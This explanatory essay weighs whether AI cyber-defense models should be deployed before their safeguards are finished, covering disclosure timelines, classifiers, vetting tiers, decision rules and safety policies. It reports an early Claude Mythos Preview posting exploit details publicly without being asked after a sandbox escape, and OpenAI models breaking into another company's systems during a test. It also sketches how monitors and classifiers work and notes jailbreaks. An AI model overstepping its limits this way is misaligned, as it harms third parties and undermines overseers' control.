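# When Defensive Urgency Justifies Deploying Before Safeguards Are Complete

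## The question and the terms it needs

Developers and governments sometimes deploy a protective tool before they have finished making it safe, because the threat it protects against could do harm in the meantime. For example, a company may have an AI model that can find dangerous flaws in software. The protections that would keep criminals from misusing it are unfinished, and other companies will soon have similar models. Should the company give the model to the people who defend banks, hospitals and power grids now?

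Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this choice in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that such abilities would spread before long, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations for defensive work and withheld it from everyone else.

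The argument for moving early rests on defensive urgency, the claim that delay leaves people exposed to a threat that early use of the tool would reduce. Its strength depends on the defender's window, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. Nobody knows in advance how long the window will last. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that, according to most assessments, China either already has models with such capabilities or is slightly less than a year away. If China already has them, the window against it has closed. The case for waiting draws on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for restraint or protection when serious harm is possible but unproven. Both sides also argue over marginal risk, the risk a release adds to existing risk, given what others have released.

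Medicine and software updates offer comparable cases because both require weighing the harm of waiting against the harm an unfinished product might do. Results are also available for urgent updates and for Covid-19 drugs that doctors used under an emergency use authorization (EUA), the US permission to use a medical product in a declared emergency on less evidence than approval requires. A large difference is that no adversary can steal a drug and use it against others.

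### From discovery to installed patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use. FFmpeg, a code library behind nearly every major video service, contained one for 16 years. When FFmpeg decodes a frame of video, it numbers the frame's slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The number 65,535 in that table marks a block that hasn't been assigned to a slice yet. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them does, and the program then treats an empty place as part of the picture and writes data outside the memory reserved for it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the flaw on its own, after years of automated testing and human review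 had missed it.

To search for bugs, they put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, identified a possible weakness, ran the program to check it, and wrote a report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a small working attack as proof. A final copy read the reports and removed the trivial ones.

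The steps that follow are slower, and people do most of them. CERT/CC, a US center that passes vulnerability reports between researchers and companies, lists six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's vendor or to a coordinator. Until that report arrives, the flaw is usually a zero-day, meaning that the people who could fix it do not know about it and no patch exists. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, ranks it against other reports, and develops and tests a fix. Then the vendor or the finder publishes an advisory, and whoever runs the software installs the patch.

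By convention, whoever finds a software flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some idea of how that time is spent. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. The count was low partly because many of the reports were recent. But a patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

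Installing fixes takes even longer. Verizon's 2026 annual study of security breaches covered more than 13,000 organizations. According to CyberScoop, they had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploiting flaws also overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the study's 19 years. All the incidents in the study happened before November 2025, so these delays predate Mythos Preview.

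A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public identifier of a known flaw and a pointer to the code change that fixed it, and the model built working attacks without further help. One of them, which gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks for this. Finding a flaw first therefore helps defenders little until users install the patch, and a defender's window has to be long enough for all six phases.

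### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An exploit is working code or a method that turns a flaw into a break-in. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take much the same understanding of what the program assumes about its input and what happens when that assumption fails. Defenders write exploits too, because an exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first. OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that attack and defense often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Such skill is called dual-use because it is useful for both. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Anthropic did not set out to train the model for this skill.

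Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them can still differ. Carlini and colleagues, for example, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain because Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search. Similarly, in tests of later models reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and the less capable Claude Opus 5 did about equally well at finding flaws in open-source projects, succeeding in 78.7% and 79.4% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 went on to hijack the program 17 times and Opus 5 only 4 times.

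A model can be good at finding security flaws but poor at exploiting them, and that difference matters for release decisions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it to the public.

### The safeguards a model can have

Safeguards are measures that keep a product from causing serious harm through misuse, theft, error or its own actions. The first safeguard for an AI model is training it to refuse requests that would clearly help an attack while still answering students and defenders. Users have found many ways to get around these refusals by rephrasing or disguising their requests, which is called jailbreaking.

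Classifiers add a check separate from the model's answer. In the system Anthropic built for Fable 5.1, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model instead. Classifiers also block some legitimate work, and Anthropic accepted more of these false alarms for Fable 5.1 because the underlying model was more dangerous.

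The same detectors can monitor use without blocking it. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview this way, according to the model's system card. Probes looked for three kinds of use: those that are almost never benign, such as writing a computer worm; those that have some honest purpose but could do great harm, such as exploit development; and those that are mostly benign, such as looking for flaws. The system blocked none of them, so that the partners could work freely. Such monitoring helps a company catch an abuser and cut off access, but it cannot prevent the first misuse.

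Vetting controls who may use the model at all. Trusted access gives vetted users a model, or functions of it, that the public can't use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is a detailed example with three tiers. Individual researchers prove their identity with a government photo ID and can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware. Firms that break into systems with the owner's permission can apply for the middle tier, for up to 75 users, if they attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and other precautions. The top tier allows up to 25 users per organization to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. No tier permits extortion or denial-of-service attacks. An approved user could still pass access on or come under pressure to do so. Anthropic's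 grounds for turning applicants away therefore include the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access to them.

All of this assumes that only the developer has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere without classifiers, monitoring or vetting. Trained refusals would be little obstacle. CSIS points out that users can easily remove the constraints from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Securing the weights is therefore a safeguard in its own right. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI added stricter isolation for its GPT-6 Astra model and encrypted the saved copies.

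A model that can run programs can do damage without being asked to. Developers limit its actions by confining it to a sandbox (a computer sealed off from other systems), restricting outgoing connections, and monitoring the tools it uses.

### What "incomplete" can mean

A safeguard may be missing, as on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude. Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic's verification program requires that review by default, so only Bedrock customers with a special data arrangement can join.

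A safeguard may exist but be untested. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it planned to test and refine new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview.

A safeguard may have been tested and still be too weak. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. "Strong enough" is a matter of judgment. OpenAI holds that no system can guarantee to stop all misuse without badly hampering defenders, and Anthropic describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1 as extremely difficult but possible. A safeguard is complete when it meets a standard, usually one set by the developer. Many developers set theirs through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must strengthen safeguards under their own policies, such as OpenAI's High and Critical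 levels.

A developer may also remove a working safeguard for some users on purpose. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with blocking, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of the blocks for vetted users. For testing, developers also keep a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

Engineers can address the first three defects with more time, by building, testing or strengthening what is lacking, so the dispute is over whether defenders can wait. More time does not help with the fourth, because a professional who tests exploits will still need the blocks off next year. There, the developer has to decide whom to trust. In either situation, a developer may rely on interim safeguards, which are temporary controls, such as a short list of users or close monitoring, used in place of safeguards that are not yet finished.

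### Three choices about release

General release makes a model available to any customer, so its safeguards have to hold against strangers, including patient and skilled ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company chose general release for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

When a model is released only to a vetted group, safety depends more on who is chosen and how well they guard their accounts. About 50 organizations had Mythos Preview in its first weeks. A good argument for giving them the model does not by itself justify general release. But under vetted release, the defenders who most need the model may never get access. CSIS names open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities as especially vulnerable. A developer can help more defenders by offering one of the model's functions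 without giving access to the model itself. For example, Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for human review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, vetted or not.

A vetted release also differs from a staged rollout, in which a small group gets the product first and the developer widens the release only if no serious problem appears. Almost anyone can be an early user in a staged rollout, because the purpose is to expose faults. In a vetted release, the developer chooses users based on what they defend and how far it trusts them.

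A model can cause trouble even in internal use, which may not look like deployment because only the developer's own staff have access. An early version of Mythos Preview did so at this stage. During a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic stresses that the sandbox was separate from the machines holding the weights and that the model showed no ability to reach them. OpenAI's policy treats development itself as a risk and requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level while the company is still building it, as well as before release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

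## The arguments for moving first and for waiting

### The urgency argument

In October 2026 OpenAI made the case for moving first in a policy proposal. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the defender's window is open now, and companies and governments should equip defenders before it closes. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers will soon have much better tools.
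2. Defenders who get such tools first will fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise use.
3. Defenders who wait for better safeguards lose those fixes and cannot make them up later.
4. Early use prevents more harm than it adds.

If all four hold, a developer should deploy before its safeguards are complete. OpenAI states this conclusion less bluntly. It also asks governments to set safety and security requirements for developers, citing, among its reasons, an incident in which its own models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems.

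In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned business leaders that AI would soon transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). CyberScoop noted that they cite no classified evidence for this forecast. The agencies urge organizations to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, disconnect whatever need not be online, and use AI in their own defense. They take no position on releasing a model with unfinished safeguards, so a developer can cite their warning about the threat but cannot claim that they support early release.

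Estimates of how long defenders have vary considerably. *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 essay by OpenAI's president, Brockman, put the attack skills of open-weight models only a few months behind those of the best closed ones. The consultancy LRQA, in a piece also titled *The Defender's Window*, estimated that the window would last 12 to 18 months from early 2026. AI and security companies predicted in a joint open letter that August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. These forecasts may well be right, but many of the people making them sell AI models or security services and would gain from the urgency either way.

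OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives two reasons why early access should help defenders more than attackers. Defenders can show an AI agent their own source code, and they can use the best models while attackers have to use open-weight ones. The first advantage disappears for open-source software, since anyone can read the code. During an internal security drive, OpenAI had more than 250 people work on its own systems and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

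The premise about added harm depends on marginal risk. OpenAI argued in its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, that models with strong cyber skills will almost certainly spread worldwide and that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. In its view, limiting the strong models to a handful of partners would therefore hold back defenders while "attackers will not wait."

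But the same reasoning lowers the benefit of early release. If a mid-tier model is good enough for many criminals, it may also be good enough for many defenders. In his essay, Brockman describes having GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already open to the public, check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. A defender who can do that with a public model gains less from early access to a stronger one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, accordingly includes the time and cost of finding an adequate substitute among the things a developer should measure before deciding to withhold a model.

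### A decision rule with invented numbers

The four premises fit into one comparison. A developer should deploy early if

*months of delay × flaws fixed per month × expected loss per flaw left open when attackers arrive*

is greater than

*added chance of a leak, misuse or accident × the loss if it happens.*

Suppose that finishing the safeguards would take four months. With the model, defenders would fix 500 flaws a month, and each flaw still open when attackers arrive would cost $2 million on average. Waiting would then cost 4 × 500 × $2 million, or $4 billion. Suppose also that early release adds a 5% chance of a disaster costing $30 billion, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. Because that is less than the cost of waiting, the developer should deploy. It should wait only if the added chance of disaster is above 13.3%, where the two expected losses are equal.

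All these figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If defenders can fix only 100 flaws a month, early release prevents $0.8 billion of harm and the developer should wait. Early release breaks even at about 188 fixes a month. A developer that is sure of its model but does not know how quickly its users install patches therefore cannot tell whether to release early or wait.

Only real fixes should count toward the benefit of moving early. In OpenAI's security drive, 37% of the findings were duplicates, and staff and agents reproduced only 19.5% of findings in a running system. Follow-up checks also showed that some fixes had entered the code but had not reached all the machines that needed them. A developer that entered raw findings into the formula would overstate the benefit, perhaps several times over.

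Estimating the loss per flaw needs similar care, because attackers never use most flaws. The economist Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied flaws disclosed before Project Glasswing by firms that later joined it, and found that attackers exploited 1.4% of them within a month of disclosure. If the same share held for flaws left open, an average loss of $2 million across all flaws would mean a loss of about $143 million for each flaw that attackers used. The true share could be higher, because better tools would let attackers use more flaws, but nobody has measured it.

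The average also has to allow for the chance that the attackers never come. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that did not arrive. If the $2 million figure assumes that attackers will certainly get comparable tools, but the developer thinks the chance is one in three, the gain falls from $4 billion to $1.3 billion and waiting is better.

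Finally, a delay does no harm if defenders can catch up before attackers arrive. Suppose attackers will arrive in 12 months. Defenders who start now can fix 6,000 flaws by then, and defenders who start in four months can fix 4,000. If the software has 10,000 flaws that the model can find, the delay leaves 2,000 more unfixed. But if it has only 4,000, both groups finish in time. The premise that waiting leaves more flaws unfixed is therefore strongest when defenders have little time and a large backlog.

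### What the rule leaves out

An average loss can hide how much depends on the worst case. Suppose that 99 disasters out of 100 cause a loss of $10 billion each, and the remaining one causes a loss of $2 trillion. The average is about $30 billion, but two thirds of it comes from the worst case. Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, because rare and extreme events account for much of the total. If the worst case instead makes up 5 in 100 disasters, the average loss rises to $109.5 billion, the expected loss from early release rises to about $5.5 billion, and the developer should wait. No developer has seen enough such disasters to tell whether the worst case makes up 1 in 100 or 5 in 100.

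The rule also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, points out that the defensive benefit goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems. A large software company may fix hundreds of flaws with an early model, while a water utility that never had access suffers the attack if the model leaks. The utility did not agree to that risk, nor to the risk that attackers arrive first if the developer waits. A developer could give extra weight to losses among people who get no benefit, or pay for their protection, but the rule does not require either.

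The rule also leaves out the options between releasing the model and waiting, but this gap is easier to close. OpenAI's April plan proposes tiers of access, with more vetting and monitoring for more powerful or less restricted models. If the danger grows, the company can block more requests, lower usage limits or withdraw access.

Suppose trusted access reaches the makers of the most widely used software, so defenders still fix 80% as many flaws. Suppose it also cuts the added chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. The table compares each option with waiting four months, using the same invented losses.

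| Option | Fixes per month | Harm prevented | Expected harm added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 500 | $4.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Trusted access | 400 | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| General release, slow fixing | 100 | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Trusted access, slow fixing | 80 | $0.64 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.34 billion |

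With these figures, trusted access does better than general release even though defenders fix fewer flaws, and it is worthwhile even when fixing is slow. The result depends on vetting to cut the risk by four fifths. If a few hundred approved users are about as likely to leak the model as the public is to misuse it, trusted access loses its advantage.

### The precautionary case

Those who favor waiting may accept the formula but doubt that anyone can estimate its values. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation, but its best-known text supports waiting less than its reputation suggests. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992, bars them from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

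Applied to software, that is a rule against waiting for proof of a threat before acting on it. People who see the model as the threat can use the rule to argue for holding the model back, and people who see attackers as the threat can use it to argue for giving the model to defenders.

The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Under this rule, a developer would have to show that early release is acceptably safe, even if critics had not shown that it is dangerous. This does favor waiting, but a developer can rarely show how a model behaves among determined attackers without exposing it to some of them.

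In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to state when extreme caution is reasonable. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying maximin to every decision would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits it to cases where the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that people cannot block any action just by imagining a catastrophe.

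Decisions about a new cyber model often meet the condition about probabilities, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. A hospital that criminals could shut down next month cares a great deal about getting a fix this month. Waiting also doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum if attackers may attack in the meantime. Gardiner's principle therefore supports waiting in a narrower set of cases, where the worst result of release is a catastrophe, the worst result of delay is bearable, and defenders would gain only modestly from the head start.

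In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. A regulator that holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. According to Sunstein, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In cybersecurity, a company may see mostly the danger of release if one of its models has just misbehaved, or mostly the danger of waiting if it has just suffered a break-in.

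Defenders of precaution have given two main replies. Some, like Gardiner, narrow the principle so that it applies only when the worst cases are clearly unequal. Sunstein accepts something similar, and in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the other reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires the principle to be applied consistently, so that the standard of harm and evidence that justifies a precaution doesn't also rule it out. If a merely possible leak is enough to justify withholding a model, then a merely possible attack on unprotected hospitals is enough to rule out withholding it, and the standard is useless. Anyone applying the principle must then require better evidence or a larger harm, until the standard no longer rules out the precaution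 it justifies.

Steel's test requires each side to apply the same standard to the risk it fears and to the opposing risk, but it does not settle which side is right. It also gives a reason to look for intermediate options, since a vetted release may pass the test when general release and a long delay both fail.

### The value of waiting

A separate argument for delay does not depend on any special fear of the worst case. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Because building can be postponed but not undone, waiting has extra value if the planner expects to learn more, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

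Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks its safeguards are as likely to hold as to fail. Releasing now would gain $4 billion if they hold and lose $3 billion if they fail. The expected gain is $0.5 billion, so by the earlier rule the developer should release. But suppose a two-month test would show whether the safeguards hold. Defenders would lose some time, so a release after a successful test would gain only $2.5 billion. After a failed test, the developer would not release. The expected gain from testing is half of $2.5 billion, or $1.25 billion, so waiting is better than releasing now, even though releasing now is better than never releasing.

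Three things could change that answer. If the test took so long that a later release would gain less than $1 billion, the developer should release now. If the developer learned nothing in the two months, waiting would only delay the release, so a developer that argues for caution should be able to say what it expects to learn and when. And if the developer could undo most of the harm from a bad release, cutting the loss from $3 billion to $0.5 billion, the expected gain from releasing now would rise to $1.75 billion and testing first would no longer be worth it.

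A lot depends on what the developer can reverse. It can cancel a customer's account within minutes, but it cannot recall published weights or make attackers forget a technique. Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore strongest against open-weight release and much weaker against access through the developer's own servers, as long as the weights stay there. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a hospital cannot make patient records private again once thieves have copied them. Where both choices can do permanent harm, quasi-option value no longer favors only delay, and the developer has to compare the two losses directly.

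### Who gains when both sides improve

The urgency argument assumes that defenders will use a head start better than attackers will use whatever reaches them. Researchers have argued for decades over which side has the advantage in cyberspace. Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for each side in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Attackers, for example, choose when and whom to strike, and one success may be enough. Defenders design the systems that attackers must get through, can watch their own networks, and can recover afterwards. Lohn asked how AI would change each argument and found no single answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that hospitals and utilities hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their reliability, a problem attackers do not have.

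In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more in a contest, the attacker may benefit at first and the defender later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and the defenders each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have not fixed. The table gives the expected number of such flaws under two assumptions about patching.

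| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better tools at first make matters worse and later improve them, but if they fix only half, better tools on both sides keep making matters worse. The defenders' eventual advantage therefore depends on patching, which lagged far behind discovery in Project Glasswing's first weeks.

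A head start helps defenders whether they fix every flaw they find or only half. If defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 50%, attackers have 5 usable flaws out of 100 in the first case and 27.5 in the second. Each figure is much lower than it would be if both sides found 50% or both found 90%. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model. In its game, an AI developer decides when each side gets a new AI model, and then a defender and an attacker race over the same set of flaws. The attacker needs only a working exploit, while the defender has to get a patch onto users' machines. Because the defender's path is longer, getting the better AI model first helps the defender, but giving it to both sides at once does not and can even hurt.

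Some of the model's assumptions favor attackers and others favor defenders. The attacker wants only to do damage, regardless of cost, but the defender can always see how far the attacker has got. Landolt and colleagues took the two sides' abilities from estimates by a panel of language models. Most important for release decisions, the protection lasts only while the attacker stays a generation behind, and a theft or a rival's open release would close that gap. The result is a good argument for trusted access over general release, but it offers much less guidance on whether to start trusted access before the safeguards around it are ready.

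Project Glasswing provides some real-world evidence. Mosk compared the disclosures of 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with those of Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm per month, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them. Freelance bug hunters who had worked only on those firms' code moved much of their effort to other companies' software, so some firms without access may have benefited too.

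The results on attacks are harder to interpret. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large firms elsewhere. The share would fall this way if the model had mostly found flaws that attackers were never going to use.

Mosk thinks defenders found flaws before attackers did, and the sharp fall in the share of flaws attacked before disclosure fits that explanation. The study gives good reason to think that publishing more fixes did not help attackers in the first months. It cannot show that early access prevented attacks on users, because Mosk could see when vendors issued fixes but not when anyone installed them. If the urgency argument is right, much of the benefit would come later, when attackers have comparable models and find fewer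 flaws to use, but for now that is a forecast.

### How early use can shorten the window

Early deployment can bring forward the attackers' arrival date, which the decision rule treats as fixed. Attackers can turn published patches into exploits, so a burst of early fixes protects people who install them quickly but exposes everyone else.

A release also shows rivals what is possible and gives them a commercial reason to hurry. It may even give them material for building their own models. OpenAI's April plan lists distillation, which means training a copy on another model's answers, among the risks the company has to guard against.

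This can wipe out the gain from moving early. In the earlier case, attackers arrive in 12 months and defenders fix 500 flaws a month. A developer that waits four months leaves defenders eight months, enough for 4,000 fixes. A developer that releases now expects them to make 6,000. But if its release prompts others to catch up and attackers arrive after nine months, defenders make only 4,500 fixes. The advantage of moving first then falls from 2,000 fixes to 500, worth $1 billion, which is less than the $1.5 billion of expected harm. If attackers arrive after eight months, the advantage is zero.

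Nobody knows how much a given release speeds up rivals, and some would have reached the same capabilities just as soon without it. A private release to a few defenders probably reveals less than a public one, although the patches still become public. This risk matters most for developers at the frontier. A company already behind three others reveals little by releasing its model, but the leader may speed up the rivals whose progress it then cites as a reason to hurry.

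### Why the most optimistic developer moves

When several developers have similar models, the decision to release can go wrong even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can act alone and the consequences fall on everyone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for the rest. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is much too optimistic.

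Suppose developers are assessing the case in the first table where general release would do $0.7 billion more harm than good. Each estimates this figure honestly, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also $0.7 billion. A single developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release is worthwhile. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 58%. To bring the group's risk back to 16%, each developer would have to wait unless its own estimate showed a net gain of at least $0.58 billion.

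Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose several remedies. The group could share its evidence before anyone acts, or it could vote. In the example, requiring three of the five to agree would cut the chance of a mistaken release to about 3%. A developer that cannot talk to the others can still consider why it might be the only one in favor, and often the most likely explanation is that it has made a mistake.

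The example overstates the problem if the developers learn from each other or use the same tests, because then their errors are not independent. But all five may then be wrong together, and a vote would not help. The curse also works in reverse if everyone must agree to a release, because the most pessimistic developer then decides instead of the most optimistic. If each of five developers could veto a release that would do $0.7 billion more good than harm, the chance that at least one would wrongly block it is again about 58%.

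Judging releases by marginal risk makes an early mistake hard to correct. Once one developer has released its model, the others can each truthfully say that their release adds less danger than it would have before. Anthropic makes a related argument about pausing alone while competitors carry on. Each later decision may be reasonable under the decision rule, but together they can leave everyone worse off than if the first developer had waited. Brockman's essay also gives a reason to doubt even a well-placed developer's estimate of the risk of releasing first. After the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, he wrote that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do.

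## What AI developers' safety policies allow

A developer that wants to release a model early must also consider its own published safety policy. Anthropic published the first such policy for frontier AI in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policies are voluntary, though California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish something similar.

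### How an if-then policy works

In most of these policies, developers promise to have certain safeguards in place before going further with a model that can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must first have classifiers that are hard to jailbreak and protection against theft of the model's weights.

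OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, and report how well the safeguards work. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of deployment. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

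Such a policy is attractive because the developer commits itself before it has a finished product to sell and a rival close behind. However, it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when explaining its own policy change. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

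Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but a developer that wanted to avoid them could use the same doubt to justify doing so. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to think its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the later ones mostly undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until the safeguards caught up. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train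 or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protection in place.

To meet the policy's third level, Anthropic built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put that level into force in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. In the same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, which theft by a few insiders would hardly affect. That may be right, but the revision also shows that a developer can change a standard just when it has to meet it.

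Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do, so if one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

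Slow government action and a US political climate that had turned against regulation also influenced the decision, as did the concern that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels on its own. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, whose strictest standard for protecting model weights is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies.

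The collective action argument is stronger for training than for release. A developer that stops training may well fall behind, while one that withholds a finished model loses revenue but can still study the model and train the next one. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release less than two months after version 3.0 took effect, and it went on to build stronger models. Anthropic could therefore have given up its full promise to pause but kept a promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards, which would have held it back less.

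### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it treats security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers mostly as a recommendation that it cannot promise to follow alone.

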